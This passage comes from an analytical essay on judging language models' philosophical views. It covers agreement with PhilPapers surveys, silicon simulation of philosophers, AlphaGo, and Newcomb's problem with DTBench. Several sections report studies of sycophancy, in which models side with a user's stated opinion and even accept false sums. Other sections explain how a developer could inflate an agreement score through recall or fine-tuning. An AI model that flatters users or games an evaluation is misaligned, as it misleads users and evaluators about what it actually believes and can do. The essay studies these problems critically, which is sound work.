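GPT-4o also gave opposite answers to the footbridge case in the two sources. In January 2025, its answer was to push the man, on the grounds that minimising harm outweighs the wrong of causing it. In the dashboard a year later, its answer in all five runs was not to push him. The difference may be due to the different prompt, an update to the model, or chance, since the earlier comparison reports only one answer per question.

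Arguments can also change a model's answers. In a small experiment, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Large and Qwen 2.5 72B each answered ten ethical dilemmas three times, then answered again after being given a strong argument for the other side. In one dilemma, taken from Sophocles, an envoy can end a war by tricking an abandoned veteran out of his bow. All three models at first approved of the deception. After an argument that it would repeat the original injustice to the veteran, Llama changed its answer in all three runs, while the other two never did. Qwen completely reversed its answer on whether a reckless driver who kills somebody deserves a harsher judgment than an equally reckless driver who doesn't. Overall, the models changed their answers in 11 of 90 cases, and Mistral never changed any.

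It's hard to tell from this whether Mistral or Qwen reasons better. Qwen may have recognised good arguments, or it may just tend to agree. Mistral may have been able to answer the objections, or it may respond less to anything new. Presenting bad arguments as well could begin to separate these possibilities, since a good reasoner should resist them.

In another informal exchange, a user relayed messages between GPT-5, which was defending moral realism, and Claude Opus 4.1, which was defending anti-realism. Claude eventually conceded. This would have raised Claude's agreement score by one point, but no one could tell from the score whether GPT-5's argument was any good.

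A model's stated views may also have little connection with what it does. When somebody asked Gemini, ChatGPT and Mistral to divide a million dollars, none of them gave anything to animals, despite the sympathy for animals that Freeborn found. The Decoder's *Same prompt different morals* describes Philosophy Bench, a set of 100 ethical dilemmas. In one, a sales executive demands confidential customer data before a deadline. Claude models refused tasks rather than lie, while Grok did almost anything users asked. Earlier versions of Claude and Grok had given the same answers about moral facts and the trolley problem.

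### What one number would leave out

The table shows how four of the models score under the match rule, based on their January 2025 answers to the ten questions from 2020 that range from the external world to the meaning of life. It then lists their answers to some questions on which they differed. The last four questions in the table aren't among the ten.

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 | Grok-2 |
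|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score out of ten | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Abstract objects | Platonism | Platonism | Leans to nominalism | Platonism |
| Ethical theory | Virtue ethics | Virtue ethics | Outcomes and duties | Consequentialism |
| Footbridge | Push | Don't push | Don't push | Don't push |
| Eating animals | Veganism | Vegetarianism | Omnivorism | Omnivorism |
| Teletransporter | Death | Survival | Survival | Survival |
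| Time | A-theory | B-theory | Leans to B-theory | B-theory |

A philosopher picked at random would match the leading answer on fewer than six of the ten questions on average. These models therefore agree with philosophers more than philosophers agree with one another, though few people would call GPT-4o a better philosopher than most professionals. If each view's chance of being true equaled its share of support, an average of at least three of a model's nine matches would be mistakes it shares with the field. The models seem more likely to be copying popular answers than reasoning independently, but ten questions and one run aren't enough to establish that.

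Three of the models have the same score but would give a user quite different advice. GPT-4o's answers, unlike Claude's, support directly killing one person to save five. Gemini received no point on ethical theory because it declined to choose between outcomes and duties.

The score also doesn't reflect how well a model's answers fit together, because the match rule marks each answer separately. GPT-4o held that a person's identity depends on psychological continuity, not necessarily on "a single, unchanging body", yet it counted the teletransporter as death because the new body would be only a replica. There may be a way to reconcile these answers, such as requiring the continuity to have the right kind of cause, but GPT-4o didn't offer one.

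Each model gave a sentence or so of explanation with its answers, but many of these explanations add little. Grok-2's explanation for answering that there is an external world was that "we generally accept" that there is one, and the answer still earned a point. Its explanation for choosing classical logic was that traditional logic is good enough for most everyday reasoning, which a defender of non-classical logic could also accept. More recent models would probably give better arguments if asked for them.

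## Experiments on imitating philosophers' opinions

Nobody told those four models to agree with philosophers, and three of them still gave nine of the ten leading answers. A developer who wanted a high score could do better with very little effort. For a survey of 100 questions with two to five options each, picking one answer takes at most about 2.32 bits of information (one bit settles one yes-or-no choice). A complete list of the leading answers therefore takes at most about 232 bits, or 29 bytes, which is about the size of the sentence "Most philosophers are atheists" in an ordinary text file. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, takes up about 16 billion bytes.

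It hardly takes an experiment to show that models can easily match philosophers' most common answers, since the survey results are public. The surveys also show how many philosophers dissent, what sort of philosopher dissents, and which opinions go together. Experiments are needed to find out whether models copy these patterns as easily.

### Recall, instruction and fine-tuning

A model may recall the leading answers from writing about the survey in its training text. Someone may instead instruct the model to answer as most philosophers would, possibly in a system prompt that the evaluator never sees. Or a developer may fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as survey questions paired with their leading answers.

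An evaluator who controls the whole prompt can rule out an instruction to imitate philosophers. Recall and fine-tuning are harder to rule out, because both depend on the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and a company may not disclose its training data. Rewording the questions probably wouldn't help much, since a model that associates philosophers with compatibilism can recognise compatibilism under another description. New questions would help more, but scoring the answers would require another survey.

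### Agreeing with whoever asks

A model can also show sycophancy, the tendency to give the answer its user appears to hold. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., December 2022) included an early test of sycophancy that used the PhilPapers questions. Language models wrote the test items, each of which begins with a short biography in which an imaginary user states an opinion. For example, the user says that she teaches philosophy and thinks the mind is wholly physical. The model being tested then chooses between two answers, one of which matches her opinion.

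Perez and colleagues tested Anthropic's models, which had up to 52 billion parameters. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) summarise the result in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*: larger models repeated the user's opinion more often, and training on human feedback didn't reduce the tendency and sometimes increased it.

Wei and colleagues then gave the same items to Google's PaLM models, which had between 8 billion and 540 billion parameters, and the larger models again repeated the user's opinion more often. When they deleted the opinion, the models no longer favoured the answer that would have matched it. On arithmetic questions, nearly all the models correctly rejected sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446 when the user offered no opinion, but they tended to accept them when the user claimed to agree.

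All these models are long out of date. Even then, Wei and colleagues noticed in preliminary trials that the public chatbots ChatGPT and Bard showed no significant sycophancy. But sycophancy is still easy to find in small models. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured it at each stage of training in three models whose developers release the intermediate versions. The table shows how often the models sided with the user on the PhilPapers items. A model that ignored the user's opinion would score about 50%.

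| Model | Before training on example conversations | After it | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) | 78% | 99% | 99% |
| OLMo 3 (7 billion) | 74% | 89% | 95% |
| Tülu 3 (8 billion) | 76% | 77% | 92% |

At the stage shown in the first column, the models have mostly just learned to continue text, and people who state a view in ordinary writing usually go on to express the same view. Yang and colleagues argue that sycophancy is largely in place before developers train a model on people's preferences between answers. The philosophy results for SmolLM3 and OLMo 3 fit this claim, but those for Tülu 3 do not, since it went from 77% to 90% during preference training.

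The rates leave out answers that took no clear side, so a model can have a high rate even if many of its answers are noncommittal. The judge, another language model, scored about a third fewer philosophy answers for Tülu 3 than for OLMo 3.

Telling a model not to flatter people seems to have a limited effect. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) tested eight system prompts on 900 items from the same collection, a third of them about philosophy. One prompt warned against sycophancy. Even with the most successful prompt, GPT-4o-mini sided with the user 89% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 77%. These are older or smaller models, and the figures combine philosophy with politics and language research, so they are weak evidence of how today's best systems would handle a question about free will.

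Sycophancy differs from the deference that Frances recommends, because sensible deference gives more weight to people who know more. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), users stated false beliefs and described themselves as beginner, intermediate or advanced. The models agreed with the false belief 63.7% of the time on average, and the user's claimed level changed any one model's rate by at most 4.4 percentage points.

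An evaluator can check for sycophancy by asking each question twice, as two users with opposite opinions. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports such a test, in which the model almost always agreed with users on both sides when asked about cats or dogs. On vegetarianism, it agreed with one side 85% of the time and never with the other, so it didn't simply agree with everybody. A similar check would make an agreement score more informative. If a model favours compatibilism when nobody states a view, but rejects it when talking to users who reject it, it shouldn't get much credit for the first answer.

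### 277 simulated philosophers

Sycophancy tests measure how readily models adopt one person's view. To find out whether models can reproduce the views of a whole profession, researchers use silicon sampling, in which they give a language model descriptions of particular people and have it answer a survey as if it were them. *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers* (Shi and Haupt, 2026) applies this method to 277 real philosophers with public profiles on PhilPeople, an online directory.

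For each philosopher, the researchers gave the model the person's workplace, PhD institution and PhD year, along with up to five specialisms and eight further interests. They then asked it to answer the PhilPapers questions as that person. They tested GPT-5.1, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, three small open models and a fine-tuned copy of one of those three. They compared the simulated answers with the ones the real philosophers had made public.

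They scored each answer from 0 for rejecting a view to 1 for accepting it, with leaning and agnostic answers in between, and calculated the variance for each question. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. It is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 0.25 if half accept the view and half reject it. The philosophers' variance averaged 0.062. The models' averages ranged from 0.026 for GPT-5.1 to 0.043 for Claude, 1.4 to 2.4 times lower. Claude's answers didn't vary at all on ten questions. Shi and Haupt's project page gives a range of 1.8 to 3.6 times lower, so the ratio seems to depend on how one processes the answers.

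Some of this loss is expected, because Shi and Haupt set the models to always give their most likely answer, which tends to remove minority views. Other methods can lose variance too. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), which predicted people's answers to one survey from their answers to another, language models kept about 84% of the human variance, while a random forest, a standard statistical method, kept 72%.

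Still, language models can lose all variety in their answers. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compares simulated people from Singapore with real respondents to the World Values Survey. The simulated answers varied less than the real ones on all 27 questions. On eight of them, seven about serious moral wrongs and one about immigration, every simulated person gave the same answer. The models kept up to 70% of the human variation on homosexuality, apparently because their training text presents it as something Singaporeans argue about.

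### Stereotypes of specialists

The models also exaggerated the connection between philosophers' backgrounds and their views. Shi and Haupt say the strongest such correlation in the full 2020 survey is 0.29, between specialising in metaphysics and holding a robust form of realism about what exists. GPT-5.1 produced a correlation of 0.93 between specialising in the philosophy of biology and holding the biological view of personal identity, on which a person is a living organism and lasts as long as the organism does. The survey shows no significant link between the two.

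The strongest correlation among the 277 real philosophers was higher, at 0.57, but a small sample with many gaps will produce some strong correlations by chance.

GPT-5.1 also connected specialists in logic with logicism, the view that mathematics is part of logic, at 0.89. In both cases the name of the specialism resembles the name of the view. A person matching words on a form might make this mistake, but would be unlikely to if they knew some philosophers of biology.

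The stereotype sometimes has a basis. In the full survey, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely to hold an Aristotelian view of practical reason. The average gap in the simulations was 69 points.

Shi and Haupt count the philosophy of religion as a case that GPT-5.1 got right, because it linked specialists with theism at a correlation of 0.88. But in the survey, 78% of specialists and 17% of other philosophers were theists, and with those shares the correlation can't be much above 0.6, however many specialists there are. GPT-5.1 correctly linked specialists with theism but overstated the strength of the link.

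Reproducing the fact that philosophers of religion tend to believe in God is evidence of recall, because a model couldn't infer it from arguments for or against God. The model must have picked it up from writing about philosophers, and has probably picked up their most popular answers too.

### Where the simulations went wrong

Shi and Haupt also measured how far the simulated answers were from the real ones on the same 0-to-1 scale, where 0.25 is the distance between accepting a view and leaning toward it. The typical error was smallest in the philosophy of science, at 0.19, and largest in the philosophy of religion, at 0.37. Among individual questions, the models did best on whether other people have minds (0.11), which hardly any philosopher doubts, and worst on immortality (0.49), arguments for theism (0.45) and politics (0.44).

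The ranking of fields does not show the large differences between models. Llama's error on religion was 0.69, while Claude's was only 0.19, lower than Claude's error on science. On logic, GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o each had about twice Llama's error.

On two questions, these errors are larger than those of a simple method that ignores the profiles and predicts the philosophers' average answer for everyone. That method's typical error would be the square root of the variance. From the variances that Shi and Haupt report, that is about 0.04 on other minds and 0.41 on arguments for theism. So on these two questions, at least, having the profiles didn't make up for whatever the models got wrong about the profession as a whole.

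Shi and Haupt then tested whether opinions that go together among humans also go together in the simulations. They calculated how strongly the answers to each pair of questions correlate, first among humans and then for each model, and correlated each model's list with the human one. The highest correlation was 0.16, for Claude. The models tended to group questions by subject, such as consciousness or theism, while the main pattern among the humans spanned logic, metaphysics and the philosophy of mind.

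The 0.16 is easy to overinterpret because the 277 philosophers had made public only 19% of the possible answers. If the missing answers were random, only about ten people (277 × 0.19 × 0.19) would have answered both questions in a typical pair, and a correlation among ten people is mostly noise. The missing answers probably aren't random, so some pairs will have had many more respondents. But even a perfect imitator would have scored well below 1, by an unknown amount.

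The study has other weaknesses, most of which Shi and Haupt acknowledge. North Americans make up 74% of the sample, compared with 50% in the 2020 survey, and philosophers who keep a public profile may differ from those who don't. Some of the supposed stereotypes involve specialisms shared by fewer than five people in the sample. Between 30% and 64% of the models' answers were missing. Shi and Haupt attribute this to refusals and unreadable replies, yet they also report that every reply from the three commercial models was readable. According to the project page, the work began as a course project at Stanford and is still under review. The general finding that the models' answers show too little variety and too much stereotyping agrees with work on other populations and is probably right, but the precise numbers are less secure.

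### What a little fine-tuning changed

Shi and Haupt fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to see whether training on real answers would help. They used 3,434 answers that 226 philosophers gave in the 2009 survey. Their method, direct preference optimisation, trains a model to prefer one answer in a pair to the other. The preferred answer was the philosopher's own, and the other was its opposite. If a philosopher accepted physicalism, for example, the model was trained to prefer "accept" to "reject".

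| | Before | After | Real philosophers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average variance per question | 0.042 | 0.028 | 0.062 |
| Mismatch in the overall spread of correlations (lower is better) | 0.155 | 0.062 | 0 |
| Match between particular pairs of questions (higher is better) | 0.064 | 0.083 | 1 |
| Typical error on religion | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Typical error on applied ethics | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Typical error on logic | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0 |

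The main improvement Shi and Haupt report is a 60% fall in the mismatch in the second row. This measure compares how many pairs of questions have strong, weak or no correlations, so a model could do well on it with the right number of strong correlations between the wrong questions. The third row measures whether the right questions are correlated, and the gain there was small.

Meanwhile the answers became less varied, and on 15 questions all the simulated philosophers now gave the same answer. Shi and Haupt suggest several possible causes, including too few examples and a training method that pushes the model toward a single "correct" position. Another may be that the 2009 answers lacked explicit details of the respondents' backgrounds, so the model could learn from them which answers are common but little about who gives them.

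The large drops in error on religion and applied ethics also call for some caution. The fine-tuned model gave many more agnostic answers, which can reduce a model's worst errors because an agnostic answer is never more than 0.5 away from the truth on this scale.

None of these studies trained a model directly to maximise its agreement score. Shi and Haupt rewarded the model for matching individuals, including those in the minority, which is a harder task. Training for agreement would need only one example per question, or a few hundred in total with some rewording. It would also take little compute. In 2023, Wei and colleagues needed about 20 minutes on 64 chips for a much larger fine-tuning job on a model of about Llama's size. A model would very probably be able to learn 100 multiple-choice answers this way, but a demonstration would still be useful for showing how much of the gain carries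 over to reworded questions.

### Physicists, philosophers of science and Daniel Dennett

Simulations can reproduce a group's average answers. In *Can Machines Philosophize?*, Michele Pizzochero and Giorgia Dellaferrera used an earlier survey on scientific realism of more than 500 physicists and philosophers of science. Participants rated their agreement with 30 statements, such as that electrons exist, that there really was a Big Bang, and that electrons are at least as real as toenails and volcanoes. Fourteen of the statements lean toward realism, eight lean against it, and the rest are compatible with either. The researchers had a language model impersonate each participant, using a description of the person's background and beliefs.

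On average, the simulated answers differed from the human ones by only a few percent, for both physicists and philosophers. The simulated people were slightly less inclined toward realism. Their answers to related statements were also much more consistent with each other than the real people's were.

The extra consistency is a failure of imitation. But people usually value consistency in a philosopher, and a very able one might well be more consistent than her colleagues. A test that rewarded models for matching the profession's usual level of inconsistency would penalise her.

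Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) had earlier imitated a single philosopher in more depth. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, they fine-tuned GPT-3 on the writings of Daniel Dennett, known for his work on consciousness and free will. They asked Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions, collected four of the model's answers to each question without picking the best, and asked people to identify Dennett's answer among the five.

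Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work correctly picked his reply over the model's 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Schwitzgebel and colleagues had expected 80%. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, and ordinary participants scored close to the guessing rate. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's replies more often than Dennett's.

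The experts did comfortably beat chance, and a model can sound like Dennett without arguing as well as he did. GPT-3 is also primitive by current standards. But its replies were prose and included reasons, so asking for a paragraph instead of a multiple-choice answer does not rule out imitation.

### Whether a harder test would stay hard

Models seem to copy philosophers' average and most popular opinions easily. They have been much worse at reproducing how much philosophers disagree and at predicting which philosopher holds which view. Someone might therefore propose a harder test that scores a model on how well it reproduces the pattern of opinions across the whole profession, including minority views.

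This would catch a model that had memorised only the leading answers, but it probably wouldn't stay hard for a developer who trained for it. The options chosen by the 925 philosophers who answered all 100 questions in 2020 would fit in about 27 kilobytes, at 232 bits each, which is less than a typical phone photo. Recording who merely leaned toward an answer would add a little more. A program that picked one of the 925 at random and repeated that person's answers would reproduce both the amount of disagreement and the links between opinions, without using a language model. The main obstacle is access to the individual answers. Shi and Haupt relied on public profiles and list a comparison with the official records as future work.

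A developer without those records could still use what models have learned about the profession. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) argues that models can often state how answers are distributed even though their own answers, collected one at a time, don't follow that distribution. A model might correctly report that 60% of a group favours some view, then choose that view nearly every time it plays a member of the group. The experiments used made-up categories, not philosophers' opinions. If the result carries over, a developer could ask the model for the percentages and have an ordinary program draw answers at random in those proportions. This would correct the variance in answers to each question, but not the links between opinions on different questions.

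It's also doubtful that the harder test would measure philosophical competence. In the metasurvey, philosophers were poor at estimating their colleagues' answers. A metaphysician can do excellent work with little idea of how many specialists in ancient philosophy favour Aristotle's account of practical reason. The test covers what Goldman calls secondary questions, such as who believes what, so a model could do very well on it without producing anything useful about whether the mind is physical.

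Evaluators could make cheating harder by running a new survey and keeping the results secret until the models had answered. Memorised answers would then be less useful, and a model would have to infer philosophers' opinions from other information about them. The test would be more interesting if the philosophers first read a new argument, because predicting their reaction might require the model to identify the argument's flaws. But to score well, a model that found a flaw most philosophers had missed would still have to predict that they would miss it.

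## Cases where greater skill and expert agreement come apart

A model that understood a subject better than the experts would sometimes disagree with them where a model that only predicted their answers would agree. Philosophy offers no clear examples, because nobody can measure a model's philosophical skill separately from its agreement with experts. The board game Go is a better place to look, because a program that plays better wins more games.

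### Predicting professionals and beating them

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and the player who encloses more of the board wins. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. DeepMind had first trained it to predict expert players' moves. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games. It began with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. Before each move, the program searched possible continuations. The developers repeatedly adjusted its neural network to assign higher probabilities to the moves selected by the search and to predict the winner more accurately.

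For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict the next move in games between human amateurs. They then tested the networks on professional games, counting how often each network's first choice was the professional's move.

| Network | Professional moves predicted |
|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% |
| Trained by self-play for 3 days | 49.0% |
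| Larger network, trained by self-play for 40 days | 51.3% |

The human-trained network predicted professionals' moves best, but the self-play program, AlphaGo Zero, was beating it within 24 hours of starting to learn. After 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games, used the same kind of network and search as AlphaGo Zero, but its training had started from human games. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master.

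Anyone who chose between these networks by their agreement with professionals would have picked the weaker player. The human-trained network had an advantage on this test because its developers had trained it to predict human moves. A language model fine-tuned on philosophers' answers would have a similar advantage when scored by its agreement with philosophers.

Agreement was still informative over most of the range. A program that moves at random matches a professional less than 1% of the time, so a score near 50% is good evidence that a program isn't a beginner. The larger self-play network was stronger than the smaller one and also matched the professionals' moves more often. Silver and colleagues report two changes to the network's design that each added around 600 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. One change made the network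 better at predicting professionals' moves, and the other made it slightly worse. A developer who kept only the changes that raised agreement would have rejected the second one.

### How human players responded

In one of its games against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move, the 37th, that it estimated a human would choose about one time in 10,000. An agreement score would count that move as a blunder. But *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human players have since moved closer to the programs. Researchers had a program similar to AlphaGo Zero replay 300 years of human games, and its moves matched the humans' more often in later games, with a steep rise after such a program became public in 2017.

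Human players also got better. *Computers and chess masters* describes a study by Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of individual decisions in human games was fairly stable until early 2017. It then improved by over half a percentage point within a year and by two points in less than two years, with younger players improving most. In another study, players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, didn't improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did. This suggests that the programs caused the improvement. Some of the disagreement between AlphaGo Zero and the professionals of 2017 was therefore probably due to the professionals' mistakes.

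These mistakes shouldn't be exaggerated. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) analysed 118,348 human games played between 1600 and 2024 and found that the programs caused only a modest, short-lived disruption in players' choice of opening moves. The professionals had evidently found many good openings on their own, and AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several of their standard corner sequences before it began to play new variations more often.

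Beheim also describes a case where professionals seem to have deferred to one player. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, criticised the eighth move of one opening. The move had been growing more popular and had a respectable win record, but it disappeared from professional play soon afterwards. A program that still chose it in 1997 would have disagreed with nearly every professional. Anyone who doubted Go Seigen's judgment could have tested the move by playing it and counting the wins.

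### One box or two

Newcomb's problem, one of the 30 questions in the 2009 PhilPapers Survey, is a case where people have measured models' competence separately from their opinions. In the problem, a person who knows the full setup can take only an opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both the opaque box and a transparent one ("two-boxing"). The transparent box contains $1,000, and the opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. A very accurate predictor has already forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the person to one-box.

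The philosopher Robert Nozick published the problem in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) sets out his two ways of reasoning about it, both of which seem valid. One starts from what the choice reveals about the prediction. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, someone who one-boxes has a 99% chance of finding the million, which is worth $990,000 on average. Someone who two-boxes has a 1% chance of finding it and a guaranteed $1,000, which together are worth $11,000 on average. By this reasoning, one-boxing seems far better, and with these prizes it has the higher average payoff whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

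The case for two-boxing starts from the fact that the predictor has already acted, so nothing the person does now can change what is in the opaque box.

| | Opaque box has the million | Opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in either column, so decision theorists say that two-boxing dominates one-boxing, meaning that it is better no matter what is already in the opaque box. A friend who could see into that box would want the person to take both boxes whatever she saw. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes the problem as a conflict between the dominance principle and the principle of maximising expected utility, which is the average value of an action's outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

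The argument for one-boxing rests on evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out. The argument for two-boxing rests on causal decision theory, which evaluates an action only by what it would bring about. Functional decision theory, a newer alternative, treats a choice as the result of a procedure that the predictor has also worked through. It recommends whichever result of that procedure would be best, and so also recommends one-boxing. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed the theory, which is popular on LessWrong, the online forum Yudkowsky founded for discussing rationality and AI.

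Nozick found that nearly everyone he asked thought the answer was obvious, and that they divided almost evenly over what it was.

### What different groups choose

| Group | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers, 2009 | 21.3% | 31.4% |
| Philosophers, 2020 | 31.2% | 39.0% |
| Specialists in decision theory, 2020 | 21% | 73% |
| LessWrong users, 2013 | 63% | 7% |

Two-boxing was the leading answer in both surveys, though well under half of philosophers supported it. PhilPapers' 2009 figures count 47.4% of respondents as "other", which includes people who skipped the question. Its 2020 figures leave out the 714 respondents (40% of the total) who skipped the question or weren't familiar enough with it. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports only 48 specialists, but their preference for two boxes is too strong to be a sampling accident.

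People outside philosophy lean slightly the other way. *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem* summarises a collection of polls by Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein, in which non-philosophers mostly split almost evenly but tended toward one box. Among philosophy undergraduates who took the 2009 survey, 40 favoured one box, 35 favoured two, and 142 gave some other answer.

Decision theorists may favour taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem because they understand it better, or because their teachers presented causal decision theory as the standard view. It is similarly unclear whether philosophers of religion tend to be theists because of their expertise or for some other reason.

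### Dai's remark and the reply from causal decision theorists

Wei Dai gives the popularity of two-boxing among professional philosophers as an example of how people often fail to recognise good philosophy. Dai has a stake in the question because he developed updateless decision theory, which is closely related to functional decision theory and, like it, recommends one-boxing.

The usual argument for Dai's side is that one-boxers nearly always leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand, so two-boxers who claim to be rational should be able to explain why they are poor. Philosophers call this the "Why ain'cha rich?" objection, after the title of an article by David Lewis. *Newcomb University* makes fun of causal decision theory in a similar way, through a character named Causey who keeps sticking his fingers into what look like ordinary electrical outlets.

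Lewis, a two-boxer, replied that the predictor has set out to reward irrationality. Two-boxers are poor because the opaque box was almost certainly empty by the time they chose. They still took all the money there was, whereas a one-boxer who finds the million could have left with $1,001,000. On this view, the fair comparison is between people who face boxes with the same contents, and among them the two-boxer always gets $1,000 more.

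Many causal decision theorists add that it would be sensible, if possible, to become a one-boxer before the predictor makes its forecast. They would take a pill that had this effect, because taking it would cause the predictor to fill the box. But they think it is too late to benefit from such a change once the boxes are on the table.

Someone who already accepts one-boxing has good reason to cite the survey as evidence of philosophers' errors, as Dai does, but a two-boxer could equally cite the LessWrong poll as evidence of errors by that forum's users. Philosophers are still arguing about the problem, as in *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), and Wolfgang Spohn has argued that even causal decision theorists should one-box.

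### Measuring competence apart from preference

In December 2024, Oesterheld, who also worked on the dataset of rated critiques, and several colleagues published a set of questions about Newcomb's problem and similar cases. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the current version, DTBench, has 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them written by Oesterheld. Of these, 407 have a correct answer that people on both sides of the dispute should accept. For example, a question may ask what causal decision theory recommends in a particular case. A second expert checked every answer. Random guessing scores 40%. The other 130 questions ask for the model's own preference and don't count toward the score.

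*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gives examples of both kinds. One competence question asks whether Alice, who is about to face Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, should buy and wear a sleep mask. To answer it, a model has to work out how seeing the money would affect her choice, and therefore the prediction. One preference question asks whether a player should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with an exact copy of themselves. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

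Oesterheld and colleagues found that models with higher competence scores were more likely to favour one-boxing and the other evidential answers. So were models that did better on two measures of general ability, MMLU and Chatbot Arena (where users vote on which of two models gave the better reply). The pattern has continued in newer models. In a more recent comparison, the correlation between competence and preferring the evidential answers was about 0.8 across all models.

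A model's overall competence helped to predict its preference for evidential decision theory even after the researchers grouped questions about the same scenario and took account of how well the model understood that scenario. They did this to test whether all models lean toward the theory equally, with weaker models' preferences looking closer to random only because those models make more mistakes when they apply it.

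Among Anthropic's models, competence and preference correlate at 0.97, but among its flagship models, release date and preference also correlate at 0.97. Something else that changed steadily over those years, such as the training text, could therefore explain the change in preference. Among OpenAI's models, competence and preference correlate at only 0.55.

DTBench also provides little evidence about why a model rejects causal decision theory. According to a comment under *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, evidential and functional decision theory give different answers to only a few of its questions. DTBench's main author also approaches decision theory from a perspective close to LessWrong's, which could have affected which questions he thought of asking, though it shouldn't affect which answers are correct.

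### Asking the models directly

In June 2025, *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reported how nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, answered the question "Would you one-box or two-box in Newcomb's problem?" Each model got the question once, with the usual prizes. All nine chose one box, though Mistral's model did so only when pressed.

In early 2026 somebody put the problem to seven newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Gemini 3, and again every one chose one box. The experimenter then asked whether their answer would change if the opaque box held at most $1,001 instead of $1 million. The idea came from Brian Tomasik, who had pointed out that a person unsure which theory is right might one-box simply because doing so could gain them so much and costs at most $1,000, a reason that disappears with the smaller prize.

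The change also affects the original argument for one-boxing. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxing is now worth about $991 on average and two-boxing about $1,010. One-boxing is better only if the predictor is right more than about 99.95% of the time.

Only DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two boxes, although Gemini became much less confident. Claude kept its answer because, with a reliable predictor, one-boxing would still pay $1,001 rather than $1,000. That reasoning is consistent if the predictor is close to perfect, which the wording allowed. But Grok still chose one box after calculating roughly the same averages as DeepSeek, which favour two, so its conclusion evidently didn't depend on its calculation.

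The experimenter also asked the models about an imaginary gene that causes both smoking and cancer, where smoking itself does no harm. Under a simple version of evidential decision theory, one should not smoke, because wanting to smoke and doing so would be evidence of having the gene. Every model that answered favoured smoking. This fits functional decision theory better than simple evidential decision theory, although defenders of evidential decision theory usually deny that it rules out smoking in realistic versions of the case.

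The February 2026 dashboard of answers to the PhilPapers questions is slightly better evidence, because each model answered five times. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, the strongest models in the comparison, chose one box in Newcomb's problem in every run. Only 31% of philosophers and 21% of decision theorists favour that answer.

Not every later result fits this pattern. In another informal test, one of Anthropic's more recent Fable models chose two boxes when asked in the ordinary way, but one box when told to ignore philosophers' consensus and think about its own position. The same instruction also greatly changed other models' answers, including those of the most capable ones.

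### Why models choose one box

Better reasoning is one possible explanation, and the correlation with competence supports it. More capable models may be better at working out the implications of being predictable. In the June 2025 test, DeepSeek-R1 reasoned this way, writing that an AI is deterministic and that a predictor could have a model of its reasoning. Newcomb's problem is more realistic for an AI than for a person, since a developer can run a copy of the model on the question in advance. But a causal decision theorist would make the same argument to a predictable machine as to a predictable human, so predictability doesn't settle which answer is right.

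If skill at decision theory tends to make one-boxing look right, it's puzzling that decision theorists favour two-boxing so strongly. Perhaps their education has misled them, as Dai would presumably say. Or perhaps something other than skill is leading the models to favour one-boxing.

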